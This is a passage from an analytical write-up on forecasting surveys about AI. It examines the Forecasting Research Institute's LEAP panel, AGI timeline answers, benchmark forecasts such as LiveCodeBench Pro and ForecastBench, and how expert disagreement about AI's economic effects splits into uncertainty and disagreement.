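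Commenters on the institute's summary disputed whether that last difference is a habit of thought. One argued that it comes from the positions the two sides have to defend. A sceptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, but someone who expects a break with history has to explain why this time will be different, which takes several steps even for a person who dislikes such arguments. Another commenter agreed that this was probably the cause but thought it didn't help the worried side, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgement. A third asked whether the worried group also trusts long arguments about subjects other than AI. The study provides no evidence on this, because it covered only AI and selected its 22 participants for disagreeing about it.

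The sceptics were more concerned than their low estimates suggest. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent.

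## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: repeated forecasts from a fixed group

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people over time. The institute sends them a new survey about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. The 2022 tournament ran once, so it can't show how its participants reacted to later news. AI Impacts repeats its survey but draws a fresh sample each time, so a change in the result may come from a change in who replied.

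*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three of these surveys, called waves. In total, 339 experts completed at least one wave: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each wave has five or six questions, which took the median expert 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90 minutes.

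Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy, whereas AI Impacts pays its respondents the same regardless of their answers. Panelists also write a rationale for each forecast, and human and language-model judges award prizes for the best rationales. The institute keeps the judging criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their rationales to them.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, made up 14 percent of the experts on the institute's original lists but 28 percent of those who responded. Employees of top AI labs made up 18 percent of the lists but 8 percent of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for traits that the institute recorded, so it wouldn't remove the bias if economists who find AI exciting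 were more likely to enrol than equally experienced economists who find it dull.

Some experts also drop out of the panel. The number completing a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, but only by another 4 percent in the third.

### Half doubt, half disagreement

For many quantities, panelists give a central forecast and two other values, one that they think the outcome has a 25 percent chance of falling below and one that they think it has a 25 percent chance of exceeding. When asked in what share of American work hours people will use generative AI in 2030, the median expert gave a central forecast of 18 percent. The experts disagreed, with a quarter forecasting 9 percent or less and a quarter forecasting 30 percent or more. The median expert's own uncertainty covered nearly the same range, with a 25 percent chance that the share would be 9 percent or lower and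 a 25 percent chance that it would exceed 28 percent.

To compare them properly, Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three answers and averaged the distributions into a linear pool. They then split the pool's variance into the average variance of the experts' distributions (individual uncertainty) and the variance of their means (disagreement), as in the example of Ada and Ben's growth forecasts. Across all questions that let forecasters express uncertainty this way, individual uncertainty made up 49 percent of the total variance and disagreement 51 percent. A survey that collected only central forecasts would have missed about half the variance.

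The split changes with the horizon. For work hours in 2025, the pool had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and individual uncertainty made up 65 percent of the variance. For 2030 the standard deviation was 22 points and the share was 53 percent. Multiplying out gives these variances:

| Forecast for | Total variance | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32 | 21 | 11 |
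| 2030 | 484 | 257 | 227 |

Individual uncertainty grew about twelvefold and disagreement about twentyfold. By contrast, Europe's economic forecasters in 2009 disagreed less at the longer horizon because most of them expected growth to return to its usual rate, whereas forecasters of AI use have no usual rate to rely on.

The fifty-fifty figure is rough, because variance depends heavily on the tails and panelists don't give the shape of the outer half of their distributions. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution, has nearly twice the variance of a normal distribution with the same quartiles. If every expert's true variance were that much larger than the fitted one, individual uncertainty would make up 64 percent of the total.

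Panelists may also share an error on the work-hours question. The survey gave them a baseline of 2 percent for the share of work hours in which people were using generative AI in late 2024. A later version of the study behind that figure estimated 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 percent. If panelists scaled up the baseline to make their forecasts, those forecasts may all be too low, and this error would not appear in either half of the variance.

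An expert's field hardly helps to predict her forecasts. In its launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, such as economists and AI company employees, showed a statistically significant difference. Chance would produce about 20. Superforecasters also did not differ significantly from experts on 69 percent of the forecasts about AI progress. Where they did differ, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they expected driverless cars to provide 8 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States by 2030, while experts expected 20 percent. So most of the disagreement is within the groups, and the eightfold gap over extinction in the 2022 tournament is a poor guide to how the same kinds of people differ on more ordinary questions.

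For some questions, the experts give a single probability. One such question concerned the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the others, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 percent, and a quarter put it above 81 percent. Some of them may have disagreed about how much help counts as substantial, but a range this wide probably also reflects different expectations of AI's future abilities.

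Splitting the variance of this forecast makes the disagreement look milder. Four forecasters at 15, 45, 70 and 90 percent can stand for the four quarters of the panel. Their mean is 55 percent, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.25. Their individual variances average 0.17, which leaves 0.08, or about a third of the total, for disagreement. That is a smaller share than for work hours, even though one quarter of the experts would bet heavily against the event and another quarter would bet at odds of four to one in favour. The share is smaller because, with a yes-or-no event, anyone who gives a probability well away from 0 and 1 adds a lot of individual variance. Half the panel would have to say 15 percent and the other half 85 before disagreement made up half the total. The shares for quantities and yes-or-no events therefore shouldn't be compared.

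### Whether, and then when

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI in two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, and be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Confusingly, a footnote instead defines AGI as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. It would help to know whether panelists saw both definitions,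 since a change of wording moved the AI Impacts dates a long way.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it happens before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The 2039 and 2065 dates describe the median expert's own uncertainty, not how much the experts disagree.

Anyone who reports "AGI by 2050" from these answers has dropped the 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. To restore it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

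| By | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047.

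These combined figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and the medians may come from different experts. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95, 80 and 50 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 90, 50 and 20 percent. Multiplying the medians, 80 and 50 percent, gives 40 percent. If the experts gave their second answers in that order, their overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 85.5, 40 and 10 percent, and the median is also 40. But if their second answers were 20, 90 and 50 percent, respectively, the overall chances are 19, 72 and 25 percent, with a median of 25. Other pairings give medians as high as 47.5 percent.

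People who are confident that AGI is coming probably also tend to expect it sooner. If so, the simple product is close to the exact figure, which comes from multiplying each panelist's own answers and then taking the median.

The two-part form avoids a problem with the AI Impacts survey, which asked doubters for dates that their forecasts didn't contain. Someone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance this century has no median date before 2100, and someone who gives it 80 percent has no 90 percent date before then. The institute first asks for the probability by 2100, the value of F(t) at that year, so every quantile of the second answer exists and doubters' answers remain usable.

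But a reader can easily mistake the second answer for the whole forecast. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in a later wave the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The conditional median was 2035, meaning that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50 percent chance it happens by 2035. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore half of 62 percent, or about 31 percent.

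### Forecasting what the panel will say

No official statistic measures AGI, so the institute resolves the forecast by letting the panel decide whether AGI exists. Forecasters are therefore predicting when most panelists will agree that it exists, which could be some time after the first system meets the definition. The median expert expects this agreement in 2050. Forecasters also have to imagine who will be on the panel by then.

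The first wave described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as best matching the general level of progress. The average expert forecast 23 percent for "rapid" and 28 percent for "slow". Murphy and colleagues originally reported these forecast vote shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

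Two critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a forecast of how many people will say something isn't the probability that it is true. Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), and the blogger titotal worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

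Suppose Ada thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be rapid. People judge progress differently, so she expects 85 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it is and 20 percent to choose it if it isn't. The share she expects on average is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the mean of the possible shares, 35 percent, even though she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23 percent. If the institute scored by absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 20 percent.

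A footnote in the original paper added to the confusion by describing the question as asking for the probability that panelists will choose "rapid", which is yet another quantity. In titotal's example, someone believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, a 90 percent chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance that it will choose "rapid" if progress is not. Under the footnote's wording, this person should answer 36 percent.

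Bouchard compared the question with asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted again. Nearly all will say yes or nearly all will say no, so Bouchard thought someone who considers an eruption 51 percent likely should answer 100 percent. That is correct if answers are scored by absolute error, but the best answer under squared error is 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0%, or 51 percent, which equals the probability of an eruption. The institute's original wording would therefore have been right if the panelists of 2030 were certain to be unanimous and correct.

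They won't be unanimous about something as vague as the general level of progress. We can run Ada's calculation backwards to see what chance of rapid progress is implied by a forecast that 23 percent of the panel will choose it:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 10% | 17% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
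| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The published figure could mean any of these. It may also combine answers to different questions, because the description of the scenarios was more than three pages long and some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had done this.

The institute made this choice because it wanted to reward accuracy, and nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without a rule for deciding whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, also argued that if a stubborn panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is still useful to know what he expects his colleagues to say. titotal agreed that scorable questions are valuable but replied that one number can't separate a panelist's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. Someone may forecast 50 percent because he thinks rapid progress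 is as likely as not, or because he thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and asking a separate, scorable question about the vote.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The sentence now reads that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. When titotal said the error had a large effect on the results, Karger replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's main findings. titotal accepted that this was fair but still considered the question a key part of the paper.

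Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and match a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A panelist who expects almost no progress has to choose this scenario, and calling it "slow" may raise everyone's idea of normal progress. Bouchard noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

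One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that other questions cover the extremes better. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. If people disagree this much about a scenario they have just read, the vote in 2030 is likely to be badly split, which would make it even harder to turn the forecast into a probability.

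The scenarios still matter because the institute now uses them as conditions in other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports results from the tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Panelists can answer such questions without knowing how likely each scenario is. But producing a single forecast of deaths requires weighting the conditional forecasts by the probability of each scenario, and the vote shares aren't a substitute for those probabilities.

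### The same people, nine months later

The eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from an earlier wave. In the summer of 2025, panelists had assigned probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at 10.

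The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' most common top choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", though most of them had not changed their minds completely.

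The average rose only slightly, but some participants made larger changes in both directions. Fifteen percent raised their expected level by more than one, 11 percent lowered it by more than one, and the other 74 percent moved by one level or less. A survey with new respondents each time would have shown only the rise in the average. Some of the movement is probably noise, since few people remember how they spread their probabilities over ten levels nine months earlier. If noise caused all the large falls and an equal number of large rises, only about 4 percent of participants made a large upward revision for any other reason.

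The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, four months of debate barely changed either group's forecasts. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the first concerns how important AI will be and the second mostly concerns how likely it is to kill people. But they suggest that on questions about progress, watching AI develop may bring the two groups' forecasts closer than debate does. Over nine months of AI news, the typical panelist's forecasts changed by much less than the gap between the panel's optimists and its doubters.

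The AGI question was new in the eighth wave, so the panel has no earlier date with which to compare 2050.

### A forecast for 2030, met within weeks

The first clear test of the panel's forecasts came from programming. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score an AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

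The score is less precise than it appears. As a reader noted in a comment on the post, the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. When the institute asked the question, the four leading models had each solved only one problem, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast of 14 percent for 2026 equals about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

Luck can account for some of that. A model with a 14 percent chance on each problem would solve at least five out of 15 about 5 percent of the time, if its successes were independent. The question also resolves on the best score that any model achieves, so each new model adds another chance of a lucky result. With ten such models, the chance that at least one of them solves five is almost 40 percent. In practice the chance is lower, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Still, a forecast of the best score should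 be higher than a forecast of a typical model's score, and some panelists may not have allowed for that.

Luck is a poor explanation for the 2030 forecast, though. The median expert expected the record to rise only from one problem to five in five years. That is very little progress for a field where, as the institute also notes, experts and superforecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Within weeks, the panel's forecast for the length of software task that AI can complete also looked too low.

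The disagreement was somewhat informative here. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030, so a reader who looked at the whole spread would have been less surprised than one who looked only at the median. But a reader couldn't have worked out from the spread whether to believe the high forecasts or the low ones.

### When AI would match the superforecasters

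In the fifth wave, panelists forecast when AI systems would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test the institute runs. Its "dataset" questions are computer-generated from published figures such as share prices, and its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms. The institute compares AI systems' performance with that of superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024, adjusting for question difficulty.

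The median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out. It quotes panelists who expected AI to win early but thought the win would mean little. One observed that the benchmark tests many systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the mark by chance. The record on LiveCodeBench Pro has the same problem.

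Linear extrapolation gave an earlier date for models matching superforecasters than any of the three groups did. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would catch up in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

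By July 2026 the institute thought AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it reported that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 41 percent of the time. It also became the first named system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

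Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the panel's question was about beating superforecasters, not matching them. Whether 2028 and 2030 were too late therefore depends on the resolution criterion as well as on how well AI performs. If matching them counts, all three groups predicted dates that were too late, and the five-year gap between the superforecasters' date and the public's gave no sign of this shared error. The trend line did better, as it had against individual participants in the 2022 tournament.

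Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human side of the comparison stopped in 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they usually discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, since it has to estimate how the 2024 superforecasters would have done on 2026 questions.

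Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Some market questions, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little more than a sports database. Five months earlier, the company had cited market questions as the area where superforecasters were nearly 50 percent more accurate than the best AI. It raised its doubts after that lead had disappeared, but they may still be valid. An AI system may also do well by copying the market. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

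Good Judgment cites the Federal Reserve's September 2025 interest-rate decision as evidence that superforecasters can do better than the market. The superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* was at times below 90. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasts of 100 and 92 percent then differ by only 0.006 in Brier score, so it would take many such questions to show that the superforecasters are better.

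Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of these problems, because people and bots answer the same new questions at the same time. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. As late as May 2026, the review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reported that the professionals had led by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments. In July, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the top professionals. The estimate extends the trend of ordinary models and adds an allowance for specialised forecasting software.

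The spring 2026 tournament was much closer. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the average margin per question between a team of the best bots and a team of professionals, with negative numbers meaning that the professionals won:

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
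| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring result is compatible with a small lead for either side but not with the margins of 2025, although the first four results suggested that the bots would fall further behind. It supports the institute's claim of rough parity without relying on superforecasters' performance two years earlier, but the human forecasters in this contest were Metaculus professionals, not Good Judgment's superforecasters.

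The institute scheduled a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. This removes the need to extrapolate from 2024, but it will address Good Judgment's other objection only if the superforecasters can work in teams and update their answers.

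## Forecasting the economic effects of AI: splitting GDP forecasts by scenario

GDP growth is not a milestone, but it may change once AI reaches one, so anyone forecasting it needs a view on AI progress as well as on the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for these views separately. Respondents forecast US growth, employment and inequality, first without any assumption about AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave the probability of each scenario.

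These answers help explain why experts disagree about future GDP. Experts may disagree about how AI will develop, or about how the same AI would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues conclude that disagreement about the economic effects is the main reason. Their figures support this for the people they surveyed, but largely because those people expect even very capable AI to change growth only a little.

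### The respondents and their forecasts

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, with prizes for the best rationales but none for accuracy.

Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3 percent) finished the survey, and 121 of those met the researchers' criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, and 37 percent had published in one of the discipline's top five journals, although the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls them "leading". Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people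 they had invited, which made little difference.

The scenarios closely resemble LEAP's. In the moderate one, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if the AI system is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and respondents were reminded that regulation or social norms might delay adoption.

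The average economist gave 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14.0 percent to rapid. (Strictly, these are probabilities that a panel of experts will judge each scenario the best match, so they still depend partly on what respondents expect of the panel, as in the dispute over LEAP.) The median economist's forecasts were as follows:

| | Latest figure | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
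|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

The economists therefore put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent, yet expect growth to stay almost the same. Their forecast of 2.5 percent is still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, including the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Those eight range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. In their rationales, economists pointed out that productivity rose only decades after electrification began. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it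 takes to build power plants and data centres.

### When one bell curve is not enough

Economists often describe a growth forecast with a bell-shaped curve, which puts most of the probability near the middle. This is reasonable if many small influences push growth up or down, but not if a single event could move the economy into a different regime.

The paper illustrates its method with two imaginary forecasters, A and B. A gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance. She expects growth of 8.0 percent if it happens and 2.0 percent if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.6 points. Her combined forecast has a mean of 4.4 percent and a standard deviation of about 3 points. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation implies a 26 percent chance of growth between 3.5 and 5.5 percent, but A thinks the chance is about half a percent. The curve also implies a 7 percent chance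 that the economy shrinks, which A considers practically impossible.

Scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts avoid this. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, let m₁ and s₁ be the mean and standard deviation of growth if it happens, and let m₀ and s₀ be the same quantities if it doesn't. Then

mean = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

variance = p × s₁² + (1 − p) × s₀² + p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)²

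The last term is the variance of a yes-or-no event, p(1 − p), multiplied by the square of the gap between the scenario means. For A it is 0.24 × 36 = 8.64, out of a total of 9.18, so nearly all her uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.

Asking for both kinds of forecast also makes it possible to check their consistency, because the unconditional forecast has to equal the probability-weighted average of the conditional ones. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate and 3.3 with rapid. The average of these medians, weighted by the mean probability the economists gave each scenario, is 2.47 percent, very close to their unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent. Karger and colleagues ran similar checks on each respondent and invited people whose answers conflicted to revise them.

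### Four sources of variance

B gives rapid progress only a 10 percent chance. He has the same standard deviations as A but different means:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Mean growth if rapid | Mean growth otherwise | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

A linear pool combines their forecasts by choosing A or B at random, drawing a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then drawing a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. Karger and colleagues use this method here because it preserves disagreement. They don't claim it gives the most accurate forecast, and their main results use medians instead.

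We can split the pool's variance by scenario first. The pooled probability of rapid progress, p̄, is the average of 40 and 10 percent, which is 25 percent. Let M₁ be the pooled mean growth with rapid progress and M₀ the pooled mean without it. Then

total variance = variance within the scenarios + p̄(1 − p̄) × (M₁ − M₀)²

A has more weight than B in M₁ because four out of five draws with rapid progress come from her. M₁ is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6. Similarly, M₀ is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24. The gap is 5.36 points, and the variance between the scenarios is 0.1875 × 5.36² = 5.39.

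Each of these two parts then splits into individual uncertainty and disagreement, as in the examples with Ada and Ben. Within a scenario, each forecaster has the same weight as in M₁ or M₀. Between scenarios, the 0.1875 is the average of A's and B's own p(1 − p), which is 0.165, plus the variance of their two probabilities, 0.0225. Multiplying each by the squared gap gives the last two of the four parts:

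| Part of the variance | Calculation | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36 | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 | 0.19 | 3% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.165 × 5.36² | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.0225 × 5.36² | 0.65 | 11% |
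| Total | | 6.05 | 100% |

So 89 percent of the variance lies between the scenarios. Most of that variance comes from A's and B's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur, but their disagreement is also mainly about how likely each AI scenario is. Their overall means are 1.64 points apart, and they would still be 1.44 points apart if, for each scenario, both used the average of their two means but kept their own probabilities.

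### Why the scenarios explain so little of real forecasts

The survey's results are very different. For growth in 2030, only 5.4 percent of the experts' variance lies between the scenarios. (The researchers merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario for this analysis.) The four parts, as shares of the total, are:

| Forecast | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
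|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B's example | 7.8% | 3.1% | 78.4% | 10.7% |
| GDP growth in 2030, all experts | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Participation in 2050, economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Participation in 2050, AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Individual uncertainty makes up about 84 percent of the variance in forecasts of 2030 GDP growth, compared with about half in LEAP's first three waves. One likely reason is that forecasters can all start from GDP's long, stable record, whereas few have a firm idea of how much AI people will use at work.

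The formula shows why so little of the variance lies between scenarios. For example, if rapid progress has a probability of 14 percent and the scenario means differ by one point, the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12. The total variance of the experts' forecasts is about 2.25, so about 5 percent of it lies between scenarios, almost exactly what the survey found.

The gap enters as a square, so the share rises quickly if rapid AI has a larger effect. Keep the 14 percent probability and the remaining variance of 2.13, and change only the gap:

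| Gap between scenario means | Variance between scenarios | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.12 | 5% |
| 2 points | 0.48 | 18% |
| 3 points | 1.08 | 34% |
| 6 points | 4.33 | 67% |

The share is small because experts expect modest effects, even though they disagree about AI progress. The middle half of economists' probabilities ranged from 17 to 60 percent for slow progress and from 7 to 20 percent for rapid progress.

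With a gap of one point, no amount of disagreement about whether AI progress will be rapid could have changed the result. If 14 of every 100 experts were certain of rapid progress and the other 86 were certain it wouldn't happen, the average probability would still be 14 percent, and all of the 0.12 would count as disagreement about the scenario. That would be only 5 percent of the variance, about a third of the 15.5 percent that comes from disagreement within the scenarios.

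The decomposition measures how much disagreement about AI progress matters for GDP forecasts, given the effects that respondents expect. It can't reveal a mistake that all respondents share, as with the professional forecasters' common error. If everyone underestimates how much rapid AI progress would affect growth, both the gap and the share will be too small.

### Participation in 2050

Disagreement within the scenarios accounts for 62 percent of the variance in AI experts' forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050, while their individual uncertainty within the scenarios accounts for 34 percent. For economists, individual uncertainty accounts for more of the variance than disagreement does. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for less than 1 percent in both groups.

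This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI experts disagree about economics and not about AI, because the scenarios fix what AI can do only until 2030. Of two experts who assume slow progress to 2030, one may still expect AI to overtake people in 2040, while the other may expect it to stay a useful assistant. Their forecasts for 2050 will differ because they disagree about AI, but the decomposition will count the difference as disagreement about its economic effects.

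The data fit this explanation. The merged slow and moderate scenario accounts for 52 of the 62 percentage points. AI experts' growth forecasts also spread out over time even when they assume slow progress to 2030. In that case, a quarter of them expect growth of at least 2.6 percent in the late 2020s, and a quarter expect at least 4.3 percent in the late 2040s. Slow adoption of 2030-era AI could explain some of that increase, but faster progress after 2030 seems a more natural reason to expect a growth rate the United States has rarely sustained. The decomposition for 2030 is therefore better evidence about the source of disagreement than the one for 2050.

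### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, writing in a passage quoted by Karger and colleagues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from a model by the research group Epoch AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference between estimates of 0.1 and 30 points at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

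Some of the assumptions behind the estimates support him. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18 percent a year by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years, while Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect only 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. But Acemoglu gets his figure by multiplying the 20 percent of tasks that AI could help with by the 23 percent of those that firms could automate at a profit. The 23 percent depends partly on costs, so even here the disagreement isn't purely about AI.

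The estimates also come from models, and the people who built a model may not believe its results. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch's model, has said that he does not predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years. Comparing published estimates can therefore exaggerate how much people disagree.

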